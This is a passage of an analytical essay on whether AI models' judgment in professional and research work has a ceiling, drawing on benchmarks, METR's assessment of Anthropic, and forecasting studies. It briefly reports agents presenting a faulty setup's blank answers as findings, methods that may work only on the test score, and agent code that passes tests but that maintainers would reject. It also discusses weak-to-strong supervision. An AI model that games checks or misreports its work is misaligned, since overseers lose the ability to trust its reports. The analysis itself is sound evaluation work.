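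InnovationEval leaves models the most freedom. The agents had to find a new technique that would improve a model's training as much as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The human technique lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents spent thousands of dollars on computing and achieved at most 15% of its improvement. Owen and Bye add in their subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise" if asked whether it can automate this research. The comparison is hard on the agents, though, because the human technique was a success, and many capable people working on similar problems in the same months probably didn't find one. A fairer target would be the typical result of a human team with the same budget.

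### Medicine, law and tax

Medicine provides a direct comparison between a model and practitioners, though the model is old. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues gave 92 practicing physicians five written cases based on real patients. The information arrived in stages, and the physicians had to decide what to do next, such as which test to order or whether to start a treatment. All of them had their usual resources, and half could also use GPT-4. Experts wrote the scoring rubrics.

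The physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it and took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone scored about the same as the physicians who had its help, with a difference of 0.9 points. There were only five cases, so the true difference could easily have been seven or eight points in either direction.

GPT-4 came out in 2023, before companies trained models on verifiable rewards at scale. Pretraining and human ratings were therefore enough for a model to perform competitively on decisions that need judgment, at least on written cases. This is a serious objection to the view that such decisions are out of reach for current training. But whoever wrote the cases had already selected the facts that mattered. A doctor on a ward has to notice those facts herself, such as that a patient who came in about his knee is short of breath.

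In law, the testing company Vals AI compared four AI research tools with lawyers on about 200 legal research questions in October 2025, and the lawyers scored a few points lower overall. The legal issue is already given in a research question, so the result mainly concerns finding and explaining the law. The corporate law tasks in APEX-Agents require somewhat more. In one, the model has to decide whether a company's leaked data counts as personal data under European law, working from a folder that also contains another client's files and privacy laws from outside Europe. However, a model grades the answers against a list of facts, so the score doesn't show whether a senior lawyer would accept the advice.

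Tax advice provides a clearer example of a failure of judgment. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests agents in 50 simulated tax practices containing 1,789 files in total. One client, Anna, moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wanted to know whether to complete its sale in October 2026 or January 2027. Under the usual US rules, a homeowner can exclude up to $250,000 of the profit from tax if she lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. The agent correctly answered that Anna would qualify on either date, but it didn't tell her that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, three years after she moved out.

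Anna hadn't asked about a delay, but sales often fall through, and at a tax rate of 15% the exclusion would save her up to $37,500. The agent had the date when she moved out and must have applied the two-in-five-years rule to answer her question. It was one step from the warning. This is the same mistake as the memo that left out the lapsing right to terminate, and a grader who checked only the question Anna asked would give the answer full marks. (Surge AI sells training data and expert graders to AI companies, so it benefits from showing that models still need them.)

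### Missing context, poor execution and poor judgment

A model can fail for at least three reasons. It may lack context, meaning information that a competent person in its position would have had. It may execute poorly, choosing the right thing to do but doing it badly. Or it may show poor judgment, making a bad decision despite having the facts and the skill.

Rerunning a task with one thing changed could show whether a failure came from missing context, poor execution or poor judgment. If the model succeeds when given more background facts, the problem was context. If it fails even with exact instructions about what to produce, the problem is execution. If more facts don't help but exact instructions do, the problem is judgment, because the instructions already contain the decision. None of these tests did this systematically, so any classification of the failures relies on individual cases.

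| Failure | Most likely cause | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting the token budget too low | Execution | It chose a reasonable experiment and ran it with a bad setting |
| Reporting the blank answers as a finding | Judgment | The signs of a faulty setup were in its own results |
| The crowded chart | Judgment, perhaps context | It could draw charts and had examples of the style |
| The malformed 3D bathroom | Execution | The client's brief said what to make |
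| Leaving out Anna's tax deadline | Judgment | It had the date and had used the rule |

The blank answers and the tax deadline are the strongest evidence of poor judgment, because it is hard to think of a missing fact that would excuse either one. The chart is weaker evidence. Epoch gave the models about as much context as a new employee gets, but a new employee can show a draft to a colleague, and the models had no help. A designer who has worked there for years has also learned which charts her colleagues reject. If two minutes of feedback would have fixed the chart, the obstacle may be the model's lack of experience at Epoch, which is Patel's argument about learning on the job.

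Feedback can't always settle the matter either, because it often supplies both a fact and a decision. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies entrepreneurship and AI, describes asking Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was a fifteen-week course website with tests, which he found accurate but joyless. When he asked for something beautiful, the model made a children's game about ringing bells. It also wrote confident explanations of the poems' rhythm and word choice without considering what Auden had said about them. The model didn't notice any of these problems itself, but it fixed each one within minutes after Mollick pointed it out.

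Mollick finds it hard to say whether the model had weak judgment, had different taste, or followed a request he hadn't specified well enough. Of his three complaints, the one about Auden's views is the clearest case of weak judgment, since anyone recreating Auden's course should want to know what he thought of the poems. The bells are more ambiguous, because Mollick had asked for a fun and engaging course and a human designer might have made the same wrong guess. But the designer would probably have asked him before building it, and knowing when to ask is part of judgment.

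Larger samples have the opposite weakness, with many failures but little detail about each one. When the Remote Labor Index began in 2025, 45.6% of the failures involved work below a professional standard and 35.7% involved incomplete or malformed deliverables. Incomplete or malformed deliverables usually indicate poor execution, but "below a professional standard" could describe the work of a designer who can't use the software or of one who thinks an ugly design is acceptable. The models in that analysis were also much weaker than Fable 5, and execution has probably improved since.

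Epoch's results give some reason to think that poor judgment now accounts for a large share of the remaining failures. The same models with the same tools did better at coding and data analysis than at designing informative experiments and interpreting results. If execution were the main problem, they should have done at least as badly on the technical tasks. But open-ended work also tends to depend more on unwritten knowledge of the organization, so missing context would produce a similar pattern. The studies show fairly convincingly that leading models make errors of judgment that an experienced professional would catch. They don't provide enough evidence to estimate, even roughly, how often this happens or how many of those errors would disappear if the model had the information its colleagues have.

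## How models perform on research decisions and forecasts

A project's result depends on many decisions and on how well they were carried out, so a bad result seldom shows which decision was wrong. A single decision is easier to grade, especially once people know what happened next. Anthropic has graded its models this way on choices that its own researchers faced, and other researchers have graded models' forecasts of real events.

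### Choosing the next step

Anthropic used records of its researchers working with Claude on open-ended problems in early 2026, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that led the work astray before it got back on track. Several Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then compared each proposal with what the researcher had chosen. It rated the proposal from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, better 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview, the best in April 2026, better 64% of the time.

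Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

Anthropic chose the moments by how well the researcher had done, so the first figure is too high to be a fair comparison and the second is too low. The same selection would skew a comparison between two equally good researchers who each choose well 80% of the time, independently of each other, if the judge picked at random between equally good choices. When the first researcher takes a detour, the second wins 90% of the time, because she wins the 80% of cases where she chooses well and half of the 20% where she doesn't. When the first researcher chooses well, the second wins only 40% of the time, because she ties in 80% of cases and wins half of those.

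So the 64% on detours doesn't show that Mythos Preview chooses better than Anthropic's researchers. It may not be a bad result either, since detours probably happen at difficult moments, when a good colleague would often go wrong too. A colleague who chose well at only 30% of those moments would win about 65% of the comparisons. The 20% on strong moves looks worse, because those moves probably came at easier moments, where an equally good colleague should win nearly half the time, unless Anthropic picked moves that were brilliant rather than just sound.

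How the models would do overall depends on how common detours are. If a quarter of a researcher's decisions were detours and the rest were strong, a model with these two win rates would have the better idea 31% of the time. It would need detours to make up about 68% of decisions to reach 50%. (Real sessions also contain ordinary moves, which neither test covers.)

The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because both models were tested on the same moments. With 129 moments, chance could shift each figure by about nine points either way. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

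The judge may also be biased, since Hong found that models prefer their own output to better human work. The test on strong moves checked for this and ruled out a judge that nearly always favors Claude, but a milder bias could remain. The judge also had information about where the researcher's choice led, but not about where the model's would have led, because nobody tried it. It could therefore favor a suggestion that resembled the eventual answer only by luck.

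All of these decisions came after someone had chosen the problem. They test whether a model can choose where to look next, which is a large part of daily research, but not whether it can identify problems worth investigating.

### Research with a score to aim for

Models do much better when people set the goal and the measure of success. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

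A more open-ended project, also from April 2026, asked whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters for professional judgment too, because a company whose graders are weaker than its model has the same problem. The measure of success was

share of the gap recovered = (result − floor) / (top − floor)

The gap is the difference between the weak supervisor's own score and the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of this gap in roughly a week. A team of Claude agents recovered 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. If the weak supervisor scored 60 points and the strong model scored 80, recovering 23% of the gap would mean scoring 64.6, and recovering 97% would mean scoring 79.4.

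The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other, which took some judgment that people didn't supply. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, so the agents could quickly detect bad ideas. The agents also put in ten times as many hours as two people working 40-hour weeks. Being able to try many ideas and keep whichever scores best reduces the need to pick the right one first.

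Trying many ideas against one score also makes it easier to find a method that works only on that test. This may be why the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A senior researcher would probably care more about that failure than about the difference between 90% and 97%.

### Success without a fixed score

Open-ended programming sessions have no score of this kind. Claude's success rate in them rose 50 points to 76%, but another Claude model judged success, based partly on whether the engineer had to correct the work. Engineers can only correct the errors they notice, so an agent that fixes an export button but overlooks a year of missing customer records might well count as successful.

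Engineers also change which tasks they give Claude as they learn what they can safely hand over, and Anthropic warns that this can shift the success rates in the short term. That probably doesn't fully explain a 50-point rise. Still, the figure is better evidence that engineers are satisfied than that Claude notices what they miss.

OpenAI's agents have similarly uneven results. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without human help, they complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a trained model. The coding tasks should have been among the easier ones if poor judgment were the agents' only limitation. They evidently still struggle with hard engineering too, so a failed research task isn't necessarily a failure of judgment.

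### How much of the research AI performs

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI. The measure sorts work into levels of automation based on a scale from Epoch AI. At the "AI leads" level, a person gives high-level instructions and supervises while the AI does most of the work.

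Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to 杨's Chinese news article *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作*. More than 90% of the work had reached the level "AI collaborates" or higher, but none had reached full autonomy.

Growth at the "AI leads" level is very fast, but a person still gives the high-level instructions there, so a model could lead nearly all of the work without ever choosing a research problem. The zero at the highest level is also hard to interpret, because a company may keep people in charge of work that a model could do alone. To learn about the model's judgment, Anthropic would have to let it choose some projects and compare their results with those of projects people chose.

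OpenAI divides work between people and AI in a similar way. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher, also working under human supervision, by March 2028.

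### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had staff working at Anthropic from August to October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

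Most of the published evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration.

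Much of this evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out. It therefore says little about how good the models' judgment has become. Nor does a faster laboratory need models with good judgment, as a standard formula called Amdahl's law shows:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / k)

Here s is the share of the work that people still do at their old speed, and k is how many times faster the rest has become. Suppose researchers spend 5% of their time choosing directions (s = 0.05), and AI makes everything else 20 times faster (k = 20). The whole job then goes about 10 times faster, although people still make every choice about direction. Even if everything else took no time, the job could go only 20 times faster.

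Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also thinks METR's result implies that researchers' labor has become roughly ten times as productive. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. She reasons that models improve through both better methods and more computing power. If computing power is growing no faster than before, methods must be improving two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor productivity has to rise by the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9 times. She raises her estimate to about 10 because ideas also get harder to find.

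This agrees with informal reports from Anthropic's staff of a speed-up of about 12 times, though such reports can be too high. If Cotra is right and people still choose directions at their old speed, those choices took up at most a tenth of their time before AI sped up the rest of their work. That is quite possible, since a researcher may choose an experiment in an afternoon and then take a month to carry it out. AI can also reduce the need for good choices by making it easy to try several ideas instead of picking one.

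Human direction could still become a bottleneck. Anthropic says that people now can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and that its employees have far more new ideas than the company can pursue. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*), so outsiders can't tell whether METR considered human direction a minor constraint or expected models to take over more of it. According to Bot Mutiny, METR did say publicly that AI can't yet produce major advances on its own in the parts of training that matter most, though Anthropic's researchers had seen "signs of life".

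The redactions cover much more than bottlenecks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. Outside readers therefore have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they can't see. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

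The cause of the acceleration is disputed. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's jump in late 2025 could be the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving later. If so, the jump is evidence that current training works well, but not that models are doing much of the research. METR agrees that factors other than AI assistance probably contributed in late 2025. It thinks AI causes most of the acceleration now, but its reasons are redacted.

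A shortage of computing power could make good judgment more valuable again. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a doubled pace of research rules out the view that such a shortage makes extra labor nearly useless, but that it could still slow research later. A laboratory with ten promising ideas and enough computing power for two has to choose which two to pursue, however quickly its agents could carry out all ten.

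### Scoring a forecast

Forecasts of real events avoid the problems with judges, because the event either happens or doesn't. The usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The forecast is a probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
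| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A forecaster who thinks an event is 80% likely, and says so, can expect an average Brier score of 0.16 (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64), where lower is better. If she says 100% instead, she can expect 0.20. She does best by stating her real belief, so training a model on Brier scores rewards good calibration.

Calibration alone doesn't improve the score much. The American lawyers with cases heading for trial reached their goals 57% of the time, but their average forecast was 64%. An adviser who always forecast 64% for these cases would score 0.250, the same as one who always said 50%. Always forecasting 57% would improve the score only to 0.245. But if half the cases had an 80% chance of success and half had a 34% chance, an adviser who could tell which were which would score about 0.19.

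### Models against the best human forecasters

Experts in Tetlock's study did only slightly better than random guessing, so researchers also compare models with a stronger group, the superforecasters, who had the best records in the forecasting tournaments that Tetlock later helped run. ForecastBench, a test that Ezra Karger and colleagues introduced in 2024, asks only about events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have seen the answers in training. In the first comparison, the superforecasters' median forecasts scored 0.096 (lower is better). The best model scored 0.122, about the same as the general public's 0.121.

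As of October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test. These later scores are adjusted for question difficulty, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. For comparison, a forecaster who correctly gave every event a 91% chance would average about 0.08, and one who correctly gave every event 89% would average about 0.10.

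The institute projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. GPT-4.5 is now several generations old, so its score is a poor guide to how Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would do. Some of GPT-4.5's success may also have come from other people's judgment. For questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events, the test can give a model the market's current estimate, and the model can score well by repeating it.

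A model that beat superforecasters would still have shown only part of what a senior professional does, because in a forecasting test someone else writes the questions and decides that they matter. A lawyer, for example, has to think of asking whether the other side will run out of money before she can estimate how likely that is.

### Training on outcomes

Training on questions with known outcomes improves forecasts. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Benjamin Turtel and colleagues trained a fairly small 14-billion-weight model on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The model also received relevant news headlines, and its reward depended on the actual outcomes. It became about as accurate as OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and better calibrated.

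This reward is much noisier than the reward from a test suite. An event with a true probability of 90% fails to happen one time in ten, and a model that correctly forecast 90% then gets a bad score. This noise averages out over thousands of questions. A company that trains on old questions also has to exclude news published after the forecast date, or the model will learn to look up answers instead of predicting them.

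In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues took pairs of competing ideas from published AI papers and asked models which idea had performed better on a set of benchmarks. Leading models of the time, such as o3, did no better than random guessing. But a version of GPT-4.1 that was trained on about 6,000 pairs and could search for related papers picked the right idea 77% of the time. On ideas about language processing, it was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for human experts.

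The experts did no better than chance, so the model's improvement from training matters more than the fact that it beat them. The improvement is direct evidence that a model can learn one part of research taste from outcomes, using a current training method. That part is narrow, because an idea can win on a benchmark and still not be worth pursuing.

Published papers also leave out most of the ideas that failed. A large laboratory could build a better collection from its own records, which include the failures, and ask a model to predict each experiment's result before it runs. The laboratory would get plenty of outcomes from thousands of small experiments a month, but very few from decisions about which problem deserves three years of work.

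## What the results can and cannot show about a ceiling

A score shows what a model can do now. We would need future scores to tell whether current training has a ceiling, and rising scores give little indication of where they will stop.

Suppose a law firm tests the best available model once a year and records the share of its decisions that a senior partner would accept. Two S-shaped curves could describe the results, where t is the number of years since the first test:

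curve A = 100 / (1 + exp(3 − t))

curve B = 75 / (1 + exp(2.70 − 1.058t))

Curve A approaches 100%. Curve B approaches 75%, which would be a ceiling in sense (a).

| Year | Curve A | Curve B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 1 | 11.9% | 12.2% |
| 2 | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 46.2% |
| 4 | 73.1% | 61.7% |
| 5 | 88.1% | 69.8% |

By year 2 the score has more than doubled twice, but the firm can't tell which curve it is following. The curves have differed by at most a quarter of a percentage point so far. On a test with 200 decisions, chance alone typically moves a score of 12% by two or three points, so the firm would need about 70,000 decisions to detect the difference. In year 3 it would need about 700, and in year 4 its 200 are enough, but curve B has already bent by then.

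An S-curve of this kind has three free parameters (its limit, its steepness and its midpoint), so three perfect measurements would determine it, as *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* points out. Real measurements contain errors. Taking more measurements helps if their errors are independent, but a test that uses the same faulty questions every year repeats the same error. Anthropic's study of next steps in research has only two measurements, too few to determine an S-curve even if both were perfect.

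The errors can also be large. METR's time horizon is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every seven months, as METR found for 2019 to 2025, that interval covers about two years of progress.

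### Predicting the bend

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, was June 6, 2025, eight months before they published. They wrote that the data alone couldn't rule out either an S-curve or continued exponential growth, and that they weren't offering a rigorous forecast.

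The next model landed well above their curve, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. The essay compares this with official forecasts of solar power, which repeatedly predicted that installations would level off, though they kept growing. All such growth must slow eventually, but not necessarily at the time someone analyzes it.

A wrong date doesn't show that there is no limit, however. Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which bears more directly on current training:

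ability = a × base × (1 + b × reasoning)

Here "base" is what a model can do without being trained to reason, "reasoning" is what that training adds, and a and b are constants. Base and reasoning each follow their own S-curve. Total ability can keep growing quickly if a new technology starts improving rapidly as an old one levels off. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of aircraft speed records. Jets replaced propellers, and each type of engine improved until it reached its limit. The last type stopped at about 3,500 km/h, and nobody paid to develop a successor.

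If AI progress works the same way, a steadily rising trend is weak evidence that current training will be enough. The next rise might come from continual learning, for example. People who expected rapid progress would then be right, but the rise wouldn't show that current training could have achieved it.

Astral Codex Ten suggests a default for people who don't know what drives a trend. If it has lasted t years, the chance that it lasts at least x more is

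t / (t + x)

Counting from 2019, AI progress had lasted seven years, so the chance of it ending within two more was 22%. But training models to reason has been a major source of progress only since OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. That trend is about two years old, so the same rule gives it a roughly even chance of ending within two more. The rule doesn't determine which trend to count, and the newer one seems at least as relevant to this question.

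A prediction of a limit is better if there is a reason to expect the limit in a particular place, as *All exponentials are eventually s curves* argues. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, recommends looking at factors such as how much training data a task has and how expensive it is to get a reward signal. A ceiling in sense (c) provides such a reason. A company can already measure how often its graders miss a decisive mistake, without waiting for the model's scores to level off. Khatri and colleagues also predicted a limit successfully by fitting S-curves, but only for one model and one training recipe.

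The unit of measurement also affects the shape of a curve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for models as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If a model improved steadily, its progress measured by time horizon would appear to speed up and then slow down.

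The choice of tasks affects how progress looks. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) collected more than 17,000 evaluations from workers, who judged how well models performed on over 3,000 text-based tasks from their own jobs. Their early results show broad, gradual improvement, while METR's data suggest sudden surges on small groups of tasks.

### Four gaps between a score and judgment

Even a perfectly measured curve may reflect something other than judgment, for four common reasons that don't all bias the answer in the same direction.

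People who build tests choose tasks they can grade, which Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, compares to searching under a streetlight. These tasks are also the easiest for companies to train on, so scores probably overstate both how good a model's judgment is and how fast it is improving. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons projected from benchmarks with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own work. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A model with a projected horizon of 33 hours would manage tasks of about one hour at OpenAI.

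If that ratio stays the same, it implies a delay rather than a ceiling. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or roughly three years at seven months each. Ho reports a similar pattern for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen, where horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at about the same rate. However, Naam says the gap at OpenAI is widening, which would fit weak transfer from checkable tasks to real work. His evidence covers only June to October 2026.

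The choice of tasks can also make models look worse. Test makers prefer tasks that current models fail, and Brand and Burnham note that the makers of one professional test used language models to make its tasks harder, which may have made them harder than ordinary work. A list of everything a job involves would help readers see what a score leaves out. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) attempts this for AI research, listing over sixty tasks and rating each from 0 to 5 for how much of it AI now does. When a benchmark score rises, a reader can check which of these tasks the benchmark covers.

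An average score can also hide a single failure that makes the work unusable. Work that meets 19 of 20 equally weighted criteria scores 95%, but a client who needs all 20 met can't use it.

| Criteria met on average | Usable jobs if failures are independent | Usable jobs if the model always misses one decisive criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 65% | 0.02% | 0% |
| 82% | 2% | 0% |
| 95% | 36% | 0% |
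| 99% | 82% | (the average can't exceed 95%) |

The average makes the model look much more useful than it is. But counting only usable jobs hides progress. The count barely moves while the average climbs from 65% to 82%, then rises very quickly. Epoch's finding that no model met its employee standard on any task is therefore consistent with both columns. To tell them apart, a tester would have to report the decisive criterion separately, such as whether each year's model warns the client about a lapsing deadline.

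A third gap arises when the grader is a model. Its mistakes change the score as follows:

score = (share of good work × share of good work it passes) + (share of bad work × share of bad work it passes)

Suppose a grader passes 90% of good work and 20% of bad work. If a tenth of a model's memos are good, the model scores 27%. If half are good, it scores 55%, and if all are good, it scores 90%. The grader therefore overstates how often a weak model does good work and understates how often a strong one does. Scores would level off at 90% even if the model had no faults left, so a reader might mistake the grader's limit for the model's.

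Tests currently probably overstate models' judgment more than they understate it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements, and METR added more open-ended tasks. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful. Automatic checks can also overstate performance. In March 2026, METR found that project maintainers would reject about half of the code changes by recent agents that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark.

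Finally, a test may withhold context that an employee would have, which makes models look worse than they are and a ceiling seem more likely. When Ho asked Claude to write an article, for example, he thought part of the problem was that it didn't know enough about his preferences. Tests such as GDPval make models look better than they are, because the models don't have to decide what is relevant.

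Changes in the context models are given can also distort a trend. If companies connect models to more of their email and files each year, the models will do better at work even if their judgment stays the same. Someone who extrapolated from those gains would expect them to continue even after the models had access to all the useful files.

### Slow economic effects

Hong and colleagues note that AI keeps surpassing people on benchmarks, but its effect on the economy is growing more slowly. Tom Adamczewski, who builds tests at Epoch AI, said on its podcast that he would have predicted much larger effects if he had known in 2020 how well models would do on GPQA, a test of difficult graduate-level science questions.

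A gap between models' benchmark scores and their effect on real work could come from a ceiling on judgment or from slow adoption. People who expect a ceiling can argue that real jobs need judgment, which models lack and benchmarks don't measure. But adoption would be slow even if models had excellent judgment, because companies have to reorganize work, settle who is liable for mistakes and persuade their staff. Greg Burnham, Epoch's head of benchmarking, thinks that even if progress had stopped with GPT-4, businesses would have kept finding valuable uses for it for some time.

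The effects could also be small because the models haven't yet become reliable enough to save time. Suppose a report takes an analyst ten hours to write. Checking a model's draft takes her three, and if it isn't good enough, she has to start again. If p is the chance that the draft is good enough, using the model takes her on average

3 + 10 × (1 − p) hours

The model saves her time only if p is above 30%. At 20% it would add an hour to her work, so she doesn't use it. At 60% it saves three hours, and at 90% six. Raising p from 0% to 30% would therefore have no economic effect, but raising it another 30 points would have a substantial one. Productivity figures could therefore stay flat even if the model were improving every month.

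Companies eager to adopt AI provide a better test. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic suggests that slow adoption explains some of the small effects elsewhere. But slow adoption can't easily explain why people at Anthropic still choose research directions. Either the models aren't good enough at choosing them yet, or the company keeps people in charge for other reasons, such as safety. Neither explanation would show that further training can't improve the models' choices.

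### What past predictions are worth

Some people think the history of failed predictions about AI already answers the question. In *“Taste” Will Not Save You*, Su (2026) recalls that two years earlier journalists were calling prompt engineering, the skill of wording requests to a model, the profession of the future. Then models improved, and careful wording mattered much less. He expects the same to happen to "taste", which people in software now say is the thing that will remain theirs.

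Su objects to the word for two main reasons. Many people use it for whatever AI can't do yet, so its meaning changes each time a model improves. After computers won at chess, people said computers would never win at Go, and after Go, people said computers would never make art. Others use the word to mean the ability to make products that the public loves, which Su thinks almost nobody has. He has worked with many talented product managers who believed they were another Steve Jobs, and none of them were.

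The first objection is a good one against a vague claim, but it doesn't apply to a fixed test, because the senior partner who reads the memos can use the same standard in 2030 as in 2026. The second objection, like the disagreements among experienced researchers, lowers the bar a model has to reach but doesn't show that a model will reach it. Commercial success also depends on luck and marketing, so a failed product doesn't prove bad taste.

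Su's argument gets most of its force from the record of people who underestimated AI. But others have overestimated it:

| Date | Prediction | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1997 | The astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go. | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. |
| November 2024 | The mathematician Terence Tao expected the hardest problems he saw from the test FrontierMath to resist AI for several years at least. | By October 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the test's hardest level. |
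| October 2025 | Andrej Karpathy said it would take about a decade to make AI agents work. | Two months later he said they were transforming programming. |
| 1965 | The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon said machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. | In 1985, programs could do only narrow parts of skilled jobs. |
| 2016 | Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. | The number of radiologists kept growing. |

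The FrontierMath score comes from OpenAI, and Karpathy's change of mind from 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*.

These five predictions were chosen because they failed, so they don't show how often pessimists or optimists are wrong. If twenty out of a hundred predictions that AI would not do something by a certain date failed, a writer could fill a page with those twenty and never mention the other eighty. Tetlock could say how accurate political experts were because he collected their predictions before anyone knew the outcomes.

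The pessimists' failed predictions were also mostly about tasks with clear results. A game of Go has a winner, and a program can check the answer to a FrontierMath problem, so people who expect a ceiling on judgment can accept both results without changing their minds. Karpathy's mistake is more relevant because an agent has to make many choices nobody specified, but programming is also where models get the most practice on work that can be checked. Failed predictions about work without clearly correct answers would be stronger evidence against a ceiling. Su's example of popular AI music is one, though pleasing listeners is very different from advising a client.

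Hinton's prediction combined a claim about AI's ability with a claim about jobs. The jobs claim failed, but AI may have largely reached the ability he predicted, since Narayanan knew of no task in radiology at which people still beat it. Ho describes how a job can survive when AI masters part of it. If a model learned to prepare better questions for a podcast, the hosts' work would shift to asking good follow-up questions during the recording. He thinks people usually expect automation too soon when they reduce a job to one activity and predict when AI will master it.

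The record justifies less confidence in anyone's predicted dates, including dates for a plateau. It is also a reason to prefer predictions that name a task, a deadline and a standard, because people can learn from those when they turn out to be wrong.

### Ho's three tasks

Ho made three such predictions in February 2026. He picked tasks from his own work, spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get a model to do it, and estimated when a model would succeed. He counted a result as a success if he would use it.

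| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance of success by the end of 2026 | Even odds by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with over forty parameters | The site worked, but its predictions were wrong and features were missing | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write a publishable article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | Rewriting it from scratch was easier than fixing it | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
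| Move a finished article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch's website | The model copied the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

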